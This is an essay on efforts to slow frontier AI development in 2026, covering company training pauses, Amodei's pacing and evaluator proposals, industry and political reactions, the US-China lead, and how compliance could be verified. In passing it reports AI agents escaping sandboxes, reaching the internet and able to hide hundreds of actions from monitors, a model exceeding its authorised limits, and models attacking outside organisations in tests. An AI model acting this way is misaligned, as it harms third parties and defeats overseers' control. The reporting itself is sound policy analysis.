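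The letter's failure to bring about a pause is only weak evidence that nobody can slow AI down. The signatories had no power over the companies, and the companies had no way to check on one another. In April 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. OpenAI may have done much of what the letter asked, for its own reasons, without anyone counting it as a pause.

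Anthropic made a firmer commitment in September 2023, when it promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, and under its new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The condition makes commercial sense, because a company with a big lead can wait without falling behind. But in a close race no developer has such a lead, so if all of them followed this rule, none would pause, even if they all thought they should.

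### What the companies paused in 2026

Both companies nevertheless held back some of their work later that year. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a pause at OpenAI in August, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes another in September. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced restrictions in a post on 31 August and a longer delay in November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

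| Developer | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | Incidents in which its models attacked outside organisations during tests | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, and outside cyber tests | Several weeks |
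| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | A public release planned for October | Open-ended when Reuters reported it |
| Anthropic, November | No incident; the company wanted a higher standard of safety | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

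OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI systems, reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

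There is no good evidence that a rival overtook OpenAI because of these pauses, but they were probably too short to show such an effect. WPXI quotes Dario Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing 25 days of training would use up about a quarter of a three-month lead. Any model a competitor released in those weeks had also been in training long before, and Anthropic was holding back some of its own work in August. Anthropic's latest delay runs until January, so it is too early to know what the company will lose by it.

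OpenAI's pauses were partly forced, because it could hardly go on training agents that kept escaping. In the same way, a car factory that stops its assembly line for two weeks to repair a dangerous machine hasn't chosen to make cars more slowly. But the pauses do show that competition sometimes leaves a company room to stop. OpenAI interrupted some of its most valuable work twice in two months, while its rivals were close behind and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

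The pauses don't show that a company would accept a year's delay, or that it would stop before an accident instead of after one. Each company also decided for itself when to resume. Nobody has tested whether a company would wait if outsiders found its repairs inadequate.

Permanent precautions may slow a company more than a short pause does. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its models as they work. If these systems flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, a company could do only about 83% as much of that work (1 ÷ 1.2), which is like losing two months every year.

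### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of choice, because no incident forced it. The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January. It reassigned more than 100 people from making models more capable to making them safer, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

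UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for some of the lost time. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. A company can therefore choose to move more slowly than it could and still move much faster than it did the year before.

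Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's price is hard to interpret, especially for a company that had first sold shares to the public on 19 November. Investors may have admired the caution, expected new regulation to favour Anthropic, or thought that six weeks didn't matter. But the case is a counterexample to any chief executive's claim that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

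### The tools to slow down later

The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) asked for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI-driven research, so that people would have the option of using them. They did not ask for a pause. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not yet exist.

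This request is more modest than the one in 2023, but it comes from people inside the companies and addresses the problem that made the earlier letter fail. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If the companies are in an assurance game, common knowledge alone could help, because each company would have more reason to expect restraint from the others.

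Anthropic had already proposed something similar. According to Scientific American, the company wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "is not inevitable", and suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development. It based the idea loosely on agreements on medium-range nuclear missiles, and said all the leading developers would have to take part and prove they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

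### Amodei's plan for pacing

In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had changed his mind about slowing down: AI's growing role in building its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack, which he thinks every leading company should treat as if it had happened to them. Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators continuing access to its work, much like the access its employees have.
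2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A company can admit evaluators without anyone's permission, and Anthropic committed to doing so immediately. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Agreements between companies are harder, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* says Amodei therefore wants limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

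He says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep developing models, but only as fast as they could make each one safe and the evaluators could confirm it. Checkpoints are one way to do this. A model that reached a certain level of ability, such as breaking into secure networks unaided, would have to pass specific safety tests before the company could develop it further or release it.

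Pacing AI can turn into halting it. A checkpoint that requires evidence of safety delays development by a few weeks if the evidence is easy to produce, but stops it indefinitely if nobody can produce the evidence. How much pacing would slow AI therefore depends on how hard safety is to achieve and how strict the tests are.

In a sequel published on 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are great and he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He also outlined a law based on five principles:

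- companies must assess the risks of their models;
- government agencies or licensed third parties must test them;
- independent evaluators must work inside the companies;
- "speed limits" must prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement;
- regulators must be able to block models whose abilities have outrun their safeguards.

La Nación reports that the speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a model could start creating its successor. Anthropic has adopted a trial version of 14 days, during which it doesn't use a new model to research the capabilities of the next one. If each model took 120 days to build its successor, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait would lengthen it by 75%. If AI became good enough at research to need only 30 days, a 90-day wait would make the cycle four times as long. The rule would therefore have the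 most effect when progress was fastest, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it. But a company could keep using older models for research during the wait.

### How others responded

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on the day the September essay came out. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He said the slowdown would be worth its considerable cost and that American competitive pressure was no excuse for recklessness. OpenAI matched the commitment on evaluators. After Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

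This agreement counts against the view that heads of AI companies believe they have no choice about speed. But it required little of them, because each endorsed a slowdown that would bind the others. Admitting evaluators requires more of a company, and outsiders can check it more easily.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, and took this as a sign that companies could manage such decisions individually. The delay shows that one company can hold back, but individual decisions work badly when each company fears that the others won't do the same, which is the problem Amodei wants governments to solve. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, had criticized Amodei for longer. In 2025 he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and accused him of thinking AI was so dangerous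 that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied this. Nvidia's revenue depends on how fast its customers buy chips, so Huang had a commercial interest in speed.

Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to Laurie Chen of Reuters. After meeting Xi Jinping later that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold China back through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies.

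### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Critics have some reason to suspect that pacing would serve the companies proposing it. A slowdown keeps the current leaders in front, and large companies can comply with elaborate audit rules more easily than small ones. If all the leaders agreed to slow down, they might also save money on research while charging customers the same prices, an arrangement economists would call a cartel in any other industry.

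Whether it is a cartel in effect depends on the rules. If the limits apply only to the most powerful models, small companies can still compete with less powerful ones, and the leading companies bear most of the burden. Amodei also opposes some rules that his industry would like. He says that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a careless company from lawsuits. Neither position shows that his motives are pure, but a company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite.

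### Would an American slowdown help China?

The Global Times objected that Amodei wanted to exclude China, while many Americans worry that he would help China. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones, but estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow the Americans. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to avoid the wind. These companies train their models on the answers of American ones ("distillation"), buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and copy methods that others have already shown to work.

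The estimate starts from the computing power of the leading American companies, which is about 16 times that of the Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose only about three months of their lead. If distillation already recovers six and a half of the 13 months for China, they would still be roughly three months ahead after giving up that half.

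Delaying the release of finished models might reduce the American lead even less. If American companies held their models back for six months to test them, Chinese companies would have six months less to learn from them. The article concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, and that the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement.

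The figures are uncertain, since they are extrapolated from past trends and scarce evidence about distillation. American companies are also trying to prevent copying. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning has reduced the data copiers can collect by 90–99%, although it expects them to find ways around this. If such defences worked, Chinese progress would depend less on what American companies release, so delaying a release would hold China back less. A lead of three months also leaves little room for mistakes. These calculations support a moderate slowdown more than a long halt.

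The Global Times has a fair point about trust. Amodei asks China to coordinate on safety while urging Washington to restrict China's access to chips and crack down on distillation. If Beijing believes the Americans want to keep it permanently behind, it has less reason to expect them to restrain themselves.

### Is the plan too weak?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had accused Amodei of committing himself to a race, supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that they would achieve much. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that developers already test their models and publish risk reports, and that what matters is who judges the results and whether a bad result stops anything. He thinks a company could write a report that satisfied the law without being candid, and says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for a California law and another for its own use.

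Mowshowitz also writes that evaluators are not getting all the access employees have, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. The promise is only a few months old, so access may improve. But if companies that want to be open find full access too expensive and inconvenient, less willing companies will find many reasons to refuse it.

His most basic complaint is that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it couldn't. Amodei's promise to stop in that case depends on the judgement of a company that would lose a fortune by stopping. Amodei thinks a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

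### What makes the pace controllable?

The supply of chips is the easiest part of AI to control. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. A few governments acting together could therefore limit how fast the world's computing power grows. They could do little about the chips already in use, so the effect would be gradual.

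The cost of training also keeps the number of developers small. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been rising by a factor of 2.4 each year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Only a few companies and governments can spend that much, and training at this scale is hard to hide because it needs huge buildings and as much electricity as a city.

Rising efficiency weakens limits on computing power over time. Epoch AI also estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 64 in four years, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $16 million, even if chips didn't get cheaper. A limit on computing power can therefore keep a dangerous capability out of most people's reach for some years, but not permanently. Regulators would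 have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more companies and universities.

But efficiency gains also depend on chips, because researchers need them to run the experiments that lead to better methods. ChinaTalk cites an argument by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that companies with little computing power have no special advantage in finding such methods. A slowdown among the richest developers would probably slow efficiency gains too.

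Open-weight models are harder to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download a model, run it and change it. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight. Once people have copied a model, no government can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards. If a model capable of designing a biological weapon were released this way, a pause in training would come too late. But someone still has to pay to train a better model, so a limit on large training runs would slow the progress of open-weight models too.

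### Checking what the computers are doing

Any agreement to slow down needs a way to catch cheating. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the weights of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could then take a sample of chips, find the saved weights and repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the record. To train a larger model secretly, a developer would have to keep every chip it used away from the inspectors.

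This method is suited to large training runs. Limits on AI-driven research are much harder to verify, because a data centre where thousands of AI agents are designing a better model can look the same from outside as one where they are writing software for customers. Both use the same chips and similar amounts of electricity, and both produce code. An inspector would have to read what the agents were doing. METR and Redwood found that OpenAI's agents could have hidden hundreds of actions, which suggests that even the company that owns the agents can't always do this.

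Evaluators who work inside a company have a better chance, since they can talk to staff and compare the records with what they see. METR's estimate that Anthropic was moving twice as fast came from this kind of access, and nobody could have made it with satellite photographs. A waiting period is fairly easy to check, because an evaluator only has to establish when a model finished training and when researchers first used it. But a government with a secret military programme would not give METR this access.

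### What the United States and China have agreed

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, their governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped and broke into a Chinese power station, because China might mistake the accident for an attack.

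The planned US-China AI incident channel needs details that neither government has announced in order to work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

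The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports no new agreement on AI. Xi said the two countries should ensure AI is always under human control, while Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. Trump's two statements are compatible if he wants each country to regulate its own companies, but they don't amount to a plan.

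Disputes over chips were an obstacle to talks on AI safety. In the same week, the United States began to require licences for shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. China threatened countermeasures. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably made talks less likely, because China could see infighting in the American government and didn't know whom to talk to. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

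### Does any limit bind?

By early December 2026, OpenAI had resumed training, and Anthropic's delay was due to end in January unless the company extended it. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September supports outside auditing but is voluntary. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. Such rules could delay a release, but none sets a maximum speed for AI development.

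Amodei's proposed law would come closer, and Congress may be more receptive to it since the Democrats won both houses in November. Trump could still veto it. The limits on pace already in force are the American export controls on chips, which the United States designed to slow down Chinese developers, not its own.
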